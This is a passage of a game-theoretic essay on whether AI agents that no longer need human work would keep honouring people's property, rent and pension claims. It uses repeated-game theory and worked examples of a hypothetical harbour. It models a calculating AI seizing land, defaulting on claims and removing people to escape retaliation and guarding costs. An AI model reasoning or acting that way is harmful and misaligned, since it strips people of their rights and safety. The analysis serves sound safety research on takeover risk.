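# Self-enforcing agreements when one party is no longer economically needed

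## How agreements hold without a court

People own houses, land, savings and shares, draw pensions, and have legal rights that protect all of these. Other people and institutions honour these claims today and have many reasons to, since the owners also work, buy, vote, sue and pay taxes. AI agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, may come to run most of the economy. Suppose they do, and people no longer supply anything useful to these agents. What would make the agents keep paying the pensions and respecting the title deeds?

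In ordinary life, the law is a good way to make agreements hold, because a court makes whoever breaks a contract pay. In *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture on game theory, the mathematician Robert Aumann (2005) pointed out that enforceable contracts let people reach outcomes they otherwise couldn't. But judges and police officers need their own reasons to do their jobs. In Aumann's example, a driver stopped for speeding doesn't offer the policeman a bribe, for fear that he will report it. The policeman would refuse a bribe anyway, for fear that the driver would report him, and the driver would do so for fear of getting into trouble by keeping quiet. If AI agents staffed the courts and the police, or could safely ignore them, the law would become one more agreement for the agents to keep or drop. So it matters which agreements parties keep when no one can force them to.

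Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, with no court or other outsider to compel it, rule on breaches or set damages. The definition comes from Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing, which is the sum of its future gains, each discounted for the wait. In a 1987 book chapter of the same title, Telser explains that the wronged party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation. The threat of ending it deters a violation only to the extent that the other party values continuing. A supplier's threat to leave therefore has little effect on a customer who has a better supplier next door.

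This calculation leaves out past conduct. Stump, Joshi and Kim (2001) report in *A Model of Self-Enforcing Agreement Use in Business-to-Business Exchange Relationships* that Telser thought it "inconsistent with rational behavior" to let the odds of continued honesty depend on past experience with the other party. Other theories of business relationships hold that long, close ties weaken the temptation to cheat. In Telser's view, though, a lifetime of useful work does not protect a worker after the work stops. Telser opens the chapter by quoting Machiavelli, who advised a prudent ruler to break faith when keeping it would harm him and "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

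### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other). In the version below, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

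Now suppose the same two players meet every year, with no known final year. Their discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on a payoff one year later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff in two years counts as 0.81. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

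A player who keeps to the rule, facing another who does the same, gets 3 every year. The whole stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who betrays gets 5 once. From the next year on both defect, so the betrayer gets 1 a year, and the total is

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

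A player who betrays gains an extra 2 once, then loses 2 in every later year. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it 14. At δ = 0.5, each is worth 6. At δ = 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4, so a player who values the future that little betrays at once, even though the payoffs in the table have not changed.

The threat also has to be one that the victim would carry out. It is here, because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from its own plan, even after someone has broken the deal. This concept gives Telser's idea a precise mathematical form. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), for example, modelled unwritten promises about pay and performance between a firm and an employee as equilibria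 of this kind.

Agreements that rest on such a threshold can collapse suddenly. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a slightly different prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half. At exactly one half, permanent cooperation and many other patterns become possible.

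### Patience and the chance of meeting again

The discount factor reflects both how patient a party is and how likely the relationship is to continue. Suppose a party weights next year's payoff at 0.95 but sees only an 80% chance that the relationship will last until then. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is still more than enough to sustain cooperation in the example above. If the chance drops to 50%, the factor falls to 0.475 and cooperation fails, even though the party is as patient as before.

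An agreement can therefore survive a constant risk of ending. A known last date is much worse, as Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains with a game of twenty rounds. In round 20 the players have no future left to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 19, so cooperating then gains them nothing, and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning runs back to round 1. It also applies if the players know only that the game will stop at some point before a fixed date, because the longest possible future still shrinks to nothing as the date approaches. With a constant chance of ending, however, the players always have the same expected future ahead of them, no matter how long they have played.

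Real people are less ruthless than this. Fudenberg and Maskin note that anecdotes and experiments both point to cooperation in games repeated many times but not forever. One explanation is that if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not purely calculating, both have a reputation to protect. The backward reasoning then never starts, and players defect late in the game instead of at the beginning. This qualifies the prediction, but it depends on players being unsure about each other.

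The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1956 that people who will bargain only once can divide the bargain into consecutive parts, so that the prospect of the next part gives them a reason to behave well in the current one. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) illustrates this with the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to produce than sperm. If a fish laid all its eggs at once, its partner might leave to look for another fish willing to lay. So the two take turns laying a few eggs and fertilising a few, and each stays because the other still has eggs to lay.

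According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, cooperation is also harder to sustain when there are many players, when they meet rarely, and when they can't quickly observe what the others have done. Each of these makes punishment for a breach later or less certain, so it weighs less against the gain from the breach.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is the general result that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. A feasible outcome is any set of average payoffs that the players could produce by some combination of actions. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minmax payoff is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best response is to defect as well.

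The folk theorem got its name because several game theorists in the 1950s believed something like it before anyone had proved it. Aumann stated it precisely and proved it in 1959. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that players who discount the future can credibly sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single game. Fudenberg and Maskin then extended the result down to the minmax payoffs for all two-player games and, under a technical condition, for games with more players.

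An equilibrium must give each player at least their minmax payoff, but that payoff can be low. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the players could settle into a five-year cycle in which both cooperate for two years, then A defects while B cooperates for three. A averages 4.2 a year and B averages 1.2. This is an equilibrium if both are patient enough, because B's alternative is permanent defection, which gives B only 1 a year. Splitting the gains evenly at 3 each is also an equilibrium, and so is both players always defecting.

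The theorem therefore describes what players can sustain but does not predict what they will do. Rasmusen calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour does. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, raise the same difficulty for AI agents, which would somehow have to settle on one of a vast number of equilibria. They add that some games happen only once (their example is nuclear war), and that players can sustain less cooperation when the discount factor is lower or the benefit of cooperating is smaller. For people who depend on an agreement with a stronger party, the theorem is mostly useful for ruling out arrangements that the parties could not sustain. It does not show that a sustainable arrangement will come about, or that its terms will be generous.

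### What the stronger party weighs

In the prisoner's dilemma the two sides are equals, and each punishes the other by withdrawing its cooperation. Aumann used a more lopsided game in his Nobel lecture. Each year Rowena divides some money between herself and Colin, either evenly, so that each gets 10, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin's only power is to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. In a single round Rowena takes the 100, and Colin accepts his 1 because it is better than zero. In repeated play he can threaten to cancel every later division if she is greedy once. Dividing evenly is then worth 10/(1 − δ) to her and greed is worth 100, so the even division lasts only if δ is at least 0.9.

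Colin's threat has a weakness that the trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma did not have. Cancelling hurts him too, so once Rowena has been greedy, he would do better to take his 1 a year than to punish her for ever. Aumann's remedy, which works if the players are very patient, is to punish Rowena only for long enough to wipe out her gain from being greedy. If Colin fails to carry out the punishment, he is penalised by Rowena dividing greedily.

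Rowena honours Colin's share because of what he can destroy, while an employer honours a skilled worker's wage because of what the worker produces. Giving each quantity its own symbol helps keep such motives apart. In a hypothetical case, AI agents run a harbour on land they rent from people.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Contribution | What the stronger party gains per period from the weaker party's cooperation | The value of the work that people still do there |
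| c | Imposable cost | The loss per period that the weaker party can inflict after a breach | The damage from people cutting off the power |
| S | Seizure value | The one-off gain from taking what the weaker party holds | The worth of the land |
| t | Human claim | What the AI gives up per period by honouring what it owes people | The rent |

The first two quantities, g and c, are reasons to keep the agreement, while s and t are reasons to break it. In Aumann's game, Colin can impose a loss of 100 a year, and Rowena gives up 90 a year by respecting his share.

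S arrives all at once, while the other amounts are spread over time, so how they compare depends on the agent's patience, δ. A loss of 1 a year starting next year is equivalent to a loss of 9 today if δ = 0.9, but only 1 if δ = 0.5. With every other number unchanged, an agent that would leave the harbour's owners alone at δ = 0.9 might take the land at δ = 0.5.

A party's leverage is how much it can change the other's payoff, either by withholding the benefit g or by imposing the harm c. A party whose g has fallen to zero is dispensable, but it may still be able to do harm. The hard part of the problem is whether that is enough to sustain an agreement.

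An agent could thus honour a human claim because it gains from dealing with people, because it fears the losses they could impose, or because it cares about them. Care does not appear in the table, but game theory allows for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that if the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are sums of money, a perfectly rational player may cooperate out of concern for the other player's income. An AI that cared about people in this way would consider at least part of the rent worth paying for their sake, and might pay it without being threatened. Building AI systems with such concerns is one aim of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI pursue what people intend. Telser's calculation and most of what follows are about gains and losses, because people would have to rely on these if the AI's care were missing or too weak.

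## What the folk theorem says when one side contributes nothing

The four quantities from the harbour combine into one condition for the AI to keep paying. Suppose people do work worth g to the AI each year, and the AI pays them t. It nets g − t a year while it keeps the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, it still gets that year's work, because people find out only afterwards, but it pays nothing and takes property worth S. From the next year on, people stop working and inflict a loss of c a year on the AI. S covers only what the land brings the AI beyond the rent it saves, such as the freedom to sell or rebuild, so that the same gain isn't counted twice.

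### The largest claim the AI will honour

At a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement for ever is worth

(g − t)/(1 − δ)

to the AI, and breaking it is worth

g + S − δc/(1 − δ).

The AI keeps the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

g − t ≥ (1 − δ)(g + S) − δc,

and moving everything except t to the right-hand side gives

t ≤ δ(g + c) − (1 − δ)S.

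The right-hand side is the largest claim the AI will honour. The contribution g and the imposable cost c enter it in the same way, since losing a service worth 3 a year hurts the AI as much as suffering damage of 3 a year. Both are multiplied by δ because the losses start a year after the breach. The last term converts the one-off gain S into a yearly amount. At δ = 0.95, getting 20 today is worth the same as 1 a year for ever, starting today.

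The table applies the formula with δ = 0.95 and S = 20.

| Contribution g | Imposable cost c | δ(g + c) | (1 − δ)S | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | none (−0.05) |
| 0 | 3 | 2.85 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none (−1) |

At g = 10 and a claim of 8.5, keeping and breaking the agreement are both worth 30 to the AI, so it is just willing to pay. At g = 1, it takes the property even if it owes people no income, because their unpaid work would be worth 20 to it over the future, while one last year of work plus the property is worth 21. With these numbers, people's work has to be worth a little over 1 a year before it can protect their property.

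When t is zero, the condition becomes S ≤ δ(g + c)/(1 − δ), so at δ = 0.95 each unit of yearly leverage protects 19 units of property. People whose work is worth 10 a year can keep property worth up to 190 to the AI, provided they ask for no income as well. The most exposed people are therefore those who own a lot and do little that the AI values, such as retired landowners.

These figures are upper limits. An AI that would pay up to 8.5 rather than lose the agreement may end up paying only 2, because the folk theorem doesn't determine which terms the parties settle on. The calculation also assumes that g is constant, and a contribution that both sides expect to shrink gives less protection.

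### Zero contribution and zero leverage

In the last two rows of the table, people contribute nothing. They can sustain a claim of 1.85 if they can inflict a loss of 3 a year, but they can't even keep their property if they can inflict no loss. An agreement needs leverage, which can come from the ability to inflict losses as well as from contributing.

Mohseni (2026) makes the same distinction in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if it depends on what they supply, or if they can do it damage that is large relative to what it can produce. So the ability to do a fixed amount of damage protects people less as the AI's output grows. Mohseni also points out that an AI that pays people only because of the damage they could do would be better off without them. In the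 table, an AI facing g = 0 and c = 3 gives up as much as 1.85 a year and gets only the absence of damage in return.

Some writers on agreements with AI leave out the case in which both quantities are zero. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, but they set aside the most capable AIs, which may neither need people nor risk anything by attacking them.

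### Why patience does not rescue the claim

In most repeated games, the remedy for a failing agreement is a more patient player. Solving the condition for δ instead of t gives

δ ≥ (S + t)/(S + g + c).

If leverage exceeds the claim (g + c > t), some δ below 1 is high enough. A more patient AI, with a higher δ, gives more weight to people's leverage. At g = 1 and c = 0, for instance, raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the largest claim from just below zero to 0.79. As δ approaches 1, the largest claim approaches g + c but never exceeds it. When g and c are both zero, the right-hand side is (S + t)/S, which is never below 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough.

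Even this makes patience look more helpful than it often is. A one-off gain S suits something the AI uses up, such as a stock of fuel. Land, power stations and mines go on yielding something every year. Suppose the property brings the AI a flow of s a year for ever, starting in the year of the breach. Breaking the agreement is then worth

g + s/(1 − δ) − δc/(1 − δ),

and the same steps as before lead to

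t ≤ δ(g + c) − s.

The factor 1 − δ, which reduced the temptation as the AI became more patient, no longer appears. The next table compares the two cases for people who contribute 1 a year and cannot punish the AI. A flow of 1 a year is worth 20 at δ = 0.95, so the two cases start out identical.

| δ | Value today of a flow of 1 a year | Largest claim if S = 20, once | Largest claim if s = 1, every year |
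|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.98 | −0.001 |

A more patient AI gives more weight to both the work it would lose forever and the land it would gain forever. However patient the AI is, the largest safe claim stays below g + c − s. If people's land yields the AI more than their leverage is worth, they have no safe claim at any discount factor.

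### A proof for the case of zero leverage

The inequality assumes that people respond to a breach by withdrawing their work and doing damage for ever. If nothing people do affects the AI's payoff, no other plan can do better, including one with gradual penalties or rewards for good behaviour.

Suppose the AI earns 10 a year and can pay people a pension of 1. People can thank it, protest, or go on strike, but the AI doesn't need their work. Whatever they choose, it gets 9 if it pays and 10 if it doesn't.

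Let M be the most the AI can get in a year, which is 10 here. The AI can get M whatever people do, so its minmax payoff is also M.

No equilibrium gives a player less on average than its minmax payoff. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proves this by noting that after any history of play, a player can choose the best reply to what the others are about to do. The AI's average payoff in any equilibrium is therefore at least M. Since its payoff never exceeds M in any year, it must equal M every year. Paying the pension, or making any other transfer that lowers its payoff, would give the AI less than M that year, so it never does so in any equilibrium, at any discount factor between 0 and 1.

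This result doesn't contradict the folk theorem, which covers only outcomes that give every player more than its minmax payoff. Here no outcome gives the AI more than M, so the theorem covers none of them. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) open their main proof by calling the theorem "trivially true" if no such outcome exists. Newer versions, such as *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), also consider only payoffs strictly above the minmax.

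A reputation for irrationality, which can sustain cooperation in a long game with a known end, doesn't help either. By varying the kind of irrational opponent a player might face, Fudenberg and Maskin can produce any outcome above the minmax payoffs, but none below them. An irrational opponent who can't affect the AI's payoff is no more of a threat to it than a rational one.

### Claims that cost the AI nothing

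The proof rules out only transfers that leave the AI worse off. If the AI has no use for a stretch of desert, it gets M whether it evicts the inhabitants or leaves them there, so both are compatible with equilibrium. Mohseni accepts a version of this point, that people lose nothing to an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. He doubts that it would apply to an AI with open-ended goals, which could use more land and energy however much it already had.

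The exception is also very narrow. In the theory, a pension that costs the AI a millionth of its income fails just as surely as a large one. A real agent might not bother to save so little, but then its indifference, rather than the agreement, would be protecting the pensioners.

Even a claim that takes nothing from the others on average can fail. Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986) showed in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting* that some outcomes that meet the minmax test cannot be sustained, however patient the players are. Sorin illustrates their point with a game in which one player picks a row, another picks a column, and a third has no move. The payoffs appear in that order.

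| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The third player, whom game theorists call a dummy, gets a positive payoff only when the others choose Bottom and Right. If they alternated between that cell and the one above it, all three players would average one half. In equilibrium, the two active players also average one half each, but the dummy gets only a quarter at every discount factor. The active players could therefore help the dummy without lowering their own average payoffs.

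The active players always share a total of 1, and each can secure half of it by choosing at random. Neither can therefore gain or lose anything in later rounds, so no reward or penalty can keep them to a plan. When the plan calls for Bottom and Right, the column player gets 0 but would get 1 by switching to Left. The only stable behaviour is for both to choose at random, which produces Bottom and Right a quarter of the time.

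### Which conditions of the theorem matter here

Much of the technical work on the folk theorem since 1986 concerns a different obstacle, which can arise only with three or more players. Fudenberg and Maskin found it in a game where three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two can hold the third to 0, but they then get 0 as well. As a result, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than a quarter each, although their minmax payoffs are 0. The players can't punish anyone without punishing themselves equally, and they can't separately reward those who punish.

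Fudenberg and Maskin excluded such games with a condition called full dimensionality. With three players, the possible payoffs must fill a three-dimensional region, not just a line or a flat surface. An agreement can then raise one player's payoff slightly without raising everyone else's, so it can reward players for punishing others.

Abreu and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that no two players have equivalent utilities, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of scale and starting point. Two shareholders whose only income is dividends from the same company have equivalent utilities, even if one owns ten times as many shares. If one cheats, the other can't cut the cheater's dividend without cutting their own.

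*The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Wen 1994) drops the condition and uses a higher minimum payoff instead. This minimum, a player's effective minmax payoff, is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when either that player or any one player with equivalent utilities responds as well as possible. In the game with identical payoffs it is a quarter, the same minimum that Fudenberg and Maskin found. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their effective minmax payoff. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen 2002) extends the result to games in which the players move in turn.

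These conditions don't prevent an agreement between one AI and one human party. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player result needs no condition on dimensions, and *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) reports Wen's finding that the effective minmax makes no difference in two-player games. The conditions would matter if several AIs shared a goal and had to punish one another. With two players, the agreement fails the basic requirement that the AI get a higher payoff from it than people could hold the AI to without it.

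Benoît and Krishna treat a repeated game as ordinary play followed by an end-game, and obtain folk theorems whenever the end-game can be made bad enough for any player who misbehaved. An AI beyond people's reach gets M in every end-game, so people cannot threaten it with a worse one.

### Whether people would carry out the threat

When c is positive, the inequality applies only if people would actually impose that loss. A threat to withdraw work is as credible as a threat to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, since neither side gains by cooperating alone. A threat to do damage is less credible if carrying it out would also hurt people, because the AI would already have taken the land.

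Suppose people can cut off an AI's power, which lowers the AI's payoff by 3 a year and their own by k a year. They contribute nothing, their claim is 1 a year, and δ and S are still 0.95 and 20. A threat to keep the power off forever has the same weakness as Colin's threat in Aumann's game, because people would do better to give up once the AI had broken the agreement.

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players resembles Aumann's remedy. The punishment lasts for a fixed period, after which both sides return to the agreement, and the period restarts if either side fails to play its part. In the example, sixteen years without power is the shortest punishment that leaves the AI no better off for having broken the agreement. The AI then resumes paying 1 a year, although it keeps the land. At δ = 0.95, those sixteen years carry about 56% of the weight that people put on the future, and later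 years carry the other 44%. People will therefore go through with the punishment if 0.44 × 1 is at least 0.56 × k, where k is their yearly loss from cutting the power, so k can be at most about 0.79. If they lost 1 a year, the threat would not be credible, even though the AI would lose three times as much.

People carry out the punishment because they expect the payments to resume. If they expected the AI never to pay again, even a punishment that took little effort would gain them nothing, and the AI would have no reason to fear being punished.

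Restarting the same punishment solves a problem that made an earlier method fail. In that method, a player who failed to punish faced a further punishment, anyone who failed to carry that out faced another, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher has to accept a payoff of −2 a round to hold the offender to 0. Each further punishment then has to last longer than the one before it. Players who discount the future care little about distant rounds, so at some point the threat of a longer punishment no longer gets them to carry out the current one.

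Some punishments also require the punisher to act at random, so it must be indifferent between the actions it might take. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that the later rewards that create this indifference must match the discount factor exactly. The paper therefore uses a stricter kind of equilibrium that doesn't need this exact match, and finds that it supports fewer outcomes. People and AIs would be unlikely to know each other's discount factors that precisely, so the smaller set of outcomes may be more realistic.

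### When the breach removes the victim

In a repeated game, the players face the same situation in every round. A breach that kills people, or permanently takes away their means of doing harm, ends that situation. If the breach is certain to remove them, c disappears from the condition and leaves

t ≤ δg − (1 − δ)S.

The contribution g stays in the calculation, because eliminating people also ends their work. Whoever eliminates them therefore loses g, but may lose nothing by eliminating people who are merely dangerous. In the row of the first table with g = 0 and c = 3, the largest claim drops from 1.85 to −1.

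If people might not survive with their power to retaliate intact, the AI multiplies c by the chance that they do. With the same numbers, a 50% chance cuts the largest claim from 1.85 to about 0.43. Below about 35%, even a claim of zero doesn't prevent seizure.

Some versions of the folk theorem cover games in which the situation changes over time. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) summarises Prajit Dutta's version, which assumes that the payoffs players can reach in the long run and their minmax payoffs are the same wherever the game starts. Eliminating a player violates that assumption, because no later play can bring the player back.

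When one side can remove the other, patience can even make conflict more likely. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model two equally strong rivals who compete for a prize every year. They can't sign a binding treaty to disarm, so each must keep spending on arms even while they share the prize peacefully. Fighting destroys part of that year's prize, but the loser is out for good and the winner takes the whole prize from then on.

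Suppose the prize is 100 a year, each side spends 5 a year on arms, and a war destroys 20 once but ends the arms spending from the next year. At δ = 0.5, the future savings of 10 a year are worth 10 today, so both sides prefer peace. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 90, so both prefer to fight. Their preference changes at δ = 2/3. Above that level, neither side can buy the other off, because the two together expect more from war than from peace.

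McBride and Skaperdas then tested this prediction in a laboratory. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on winning a conflict, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, most clearly in comparison with a one-round game. Pedro Dal Bó had earlier varied the chance of continuing in a prisoner's dilemma and found that people cooperated more when it was higher. The opposite results fit the theory, since a betrayed player in Dal Bó's experiment remained in the game and could retaliate.

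Related models reach similar results. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, find that fully informed, rational rivals may go to war because an advantage won today compounds over time. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, conflict wastes more when the rivals value the future more and when their resources could grow faster. If these results apply to AI, such a rivalry would be more dangerous in an economy that AI causes to grow quickly than in a stagnant one.

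The rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model are equals, and each risks being the one that disappears. An AI much stronger than people would run less risk, but it could have the same motive, because guarding against human retaliation costs something every year. Call that cost d. If removing people is certain to succeed and ends the need for guards, the condition becomes

t ≤ δ(g − d) − (1 − δ)S.

With g = 2, δ = 0.95 and S = 20, the largest claim that people can sustain is 0.9 if they pose no danger. It falls to −0.05 if the AI has to spend 1 a year guarding against them. People are therefore worse off making a threat than making none if the AI can wipe out both them and the threat.

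## Why an agreement can fail before the contribution reaches zero

So far g, the AI's yearly gain from people's work, has been constant. If AI systems keep improving, g will probably fall, and both sides will see it falling. The agreement can then break down while people are still useful, because each side acts now on what it expects the other to do later.

### A known last year

Suppose everyone knows that people's work at the harbour will be worth 10 a year to the AI through year 30, and nothing after that. People find the work a burden and do it only so that the AI will leave their land alone, and their only way to punish the AI is to stop working. In year 30 the AI has no future work to lose, so it takes the land. People expect this, so they don't work that year. As in Rasmusen's game of twenty rounds, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, and the agreement fails from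 year 1.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It has two well-known exceptions, and people might hope that one of them would save the harbour.

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) gives one exception, a folk theorem for long games with a fixed end. It applies when a single round has several equilibria that a player ranks differently. Suppose the AI and the dockers must follow the same timetable in the final year. The AI earns 6 under one timetable and 2 under another, and neither side gains by departing from whichever timetable the other is using. People can then promise the good timetable if the AI behaves in the year before, and threaten the bad one if it doesn't. Cheating would lose the AI 4 in the final year, so, leaving discounting aside, it won't cheat for a gain of less than 4. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection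 is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Such a threat is useless against an AI that gets M in every ending. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) shows that if the others cannot influence a player near the end, that player gets its single-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game and whatever the discount factor.

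The influence can be indirect, though. In Smith's example, only one of three players has two different equilibrium payoffs. The threat of the lower payoff makes that player act against its short-term interest for a few rounds. This changes what a second player can earn, which lets the others influence the second player. These two players can then together influence the third. Without discounting, the second player can be influenced only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and the third only if it lasts at least 19. People with no direct leverage over an AI would therefore need leverage over another party that has it.

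Even a usable threat may not last until the end. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) points out that equilibria that rely on such threats may be vulnerable to renegotiation. If the bad timetable also hurts the dockers, both sides may prefer to overlook the offence.

The players can also create a threat deliberately. In a later example by Benoît and Krishna, two partners face a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains 3. At the start, each puts money into a joint account that will hold 8 at the end, and they get the money only if both name the same division. They plan to take 4 each, but to leave nothing for a partner who cheated in the last round. With δ = 0.95 and a matching interest rate, each needs to deposit only about 0.29 if the account grows for 51 years. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some firms give at retirement may work similarly.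 But the account deters the AI from cheating only if the AI still needs people's agreement to get the money.

### Doubt about the other side

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) describes the other exception, in which one player sees a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A calculating player gains by imitating tit for tat, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that it is calculating, and both would defect from then on.

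Suppose each player gets 1 point when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, while a betrayal gives the betrayer 1.5 points and the victim −1. If the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is 10%, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that a calculating player keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, it cooperates for at least the first 928. The bound of 72 rounds is conservative and doesn't grow with the length of the game.

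A very small doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation. It can survive even if both players know that the imitator is calculating, provided that this isn't common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end). The imitator then tries to deceive the other player, who pretends to be deceived because they do better by doing so. Once the imitator's calculation is common knowledge, both defect immediately.

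Suppose people at the harbour think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the AI is honourable and will always respect the land of those who keep working. If the land is worth 200 to them, going to work in year 30 is worth up to 10 in effort, even though a calculating AI will take the land that year. A calculating AI therefore expects them to turn up in year 30, so it has a reason to leave the land alone until then. Their doubt protects the land for 29 years, but from year 30 only an honourable AI will respect it.

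### A contribution that shrinks by a tenth each year

A gradual decline is more plausible than a sudden stop. Suppose people's contribution is 10 in year 0 and falls by 10% a year. The AI pays people for each day's work that same day, so they keep working as long as it leaves them alone. The AI's gain after paying them is g. It owes them no other income, people can do no damage, and δ is 0.95.

The AI can take the land in any year, so each year it compares taking it now with taking it a year later. If it waits, it gets another year of work but receives S a year late. It therefore waits as long as

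δ × (next year's g) ≥ (1 − δ)S.

With S = 20, the right-hand side is 1. In year 20, the next year's work is worth 1.04 to the AI, so it waits. In year 21, the next year's work is worth 0.94, so the AI takes the land. A yearly claim makes waiting less worthwhile, so the AI would take the land earlier.

| Value of the land (S) | Yearly claim | Year of seizure | Contribution that year, as a share of the original |
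|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 21 | 11% |
| 20 | 1 | 14 | 23% |
| 50 | 0 | 12 | 28% |

The contribution has not reached zero in any of these cases. Owners of valuable land lose it while they still do more than a quarter of their original work, and they would have kept it longer if the land had been worth less.

A more patient AI waits longer to seize the land only if it gains from the seizure just once. With S = 20, raising δ to 0.99 delays the seizure from year 21 to year 37. If the land instead yields the AI 1 a year forever, the seizure still happens in year 21.

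The AI can wait because the land will still be there next year. But if people are about to finish a defence that will make the land impossible to take, the AI has to take it now or never, so it compares S with all the work still to come. With S = 20, it would take the land in any year from year 11 on, and in year 11 people still supply 31% of their original contribution. People could therefore lose ten years of peace by announcing a future safeguard.

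All these dates assume that people would work even in the year of the seizure. If they work only to protect their land, the reasoning about a known last year applies again. From year 21 the AI would take the land whatever people do, so they wouldn't work in year 21. The AI would then have no reason to wait in year 20, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year 0. The agreement therefore unravels even though the contribution never reaches zero in this example.

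People could try to prevent this by letting their claim shrink along with their contribution. At δ = 0.95, land is safe if it is worth no more than 19 times the next year's work. People could then hold land worth 18.7 in year 21 and about 7.2 in year 30, if they hand over the rest in time. The agreement would then have no fixed year in which it must end, provided the burden of the work shrinks too.

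A theorem by Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta, reported by Benoît and Krishna, supports this idea for a related problem, games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. If players have a finite number of actions and the single-round game has only one equilibrium, cooperation unravels even though no round is certain to be the last. If players can adjust their actions by any small amount, some cooperation can survive, as long as the chance doesn't fall too fast. A chance that is 1 in 100 in round 100 and 1 in 1,000 in round 1,000 falls slowly enough. But this cooperation also dwindles, and at the harbour people end up with almost nothing.

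### When the value of a relationship changes

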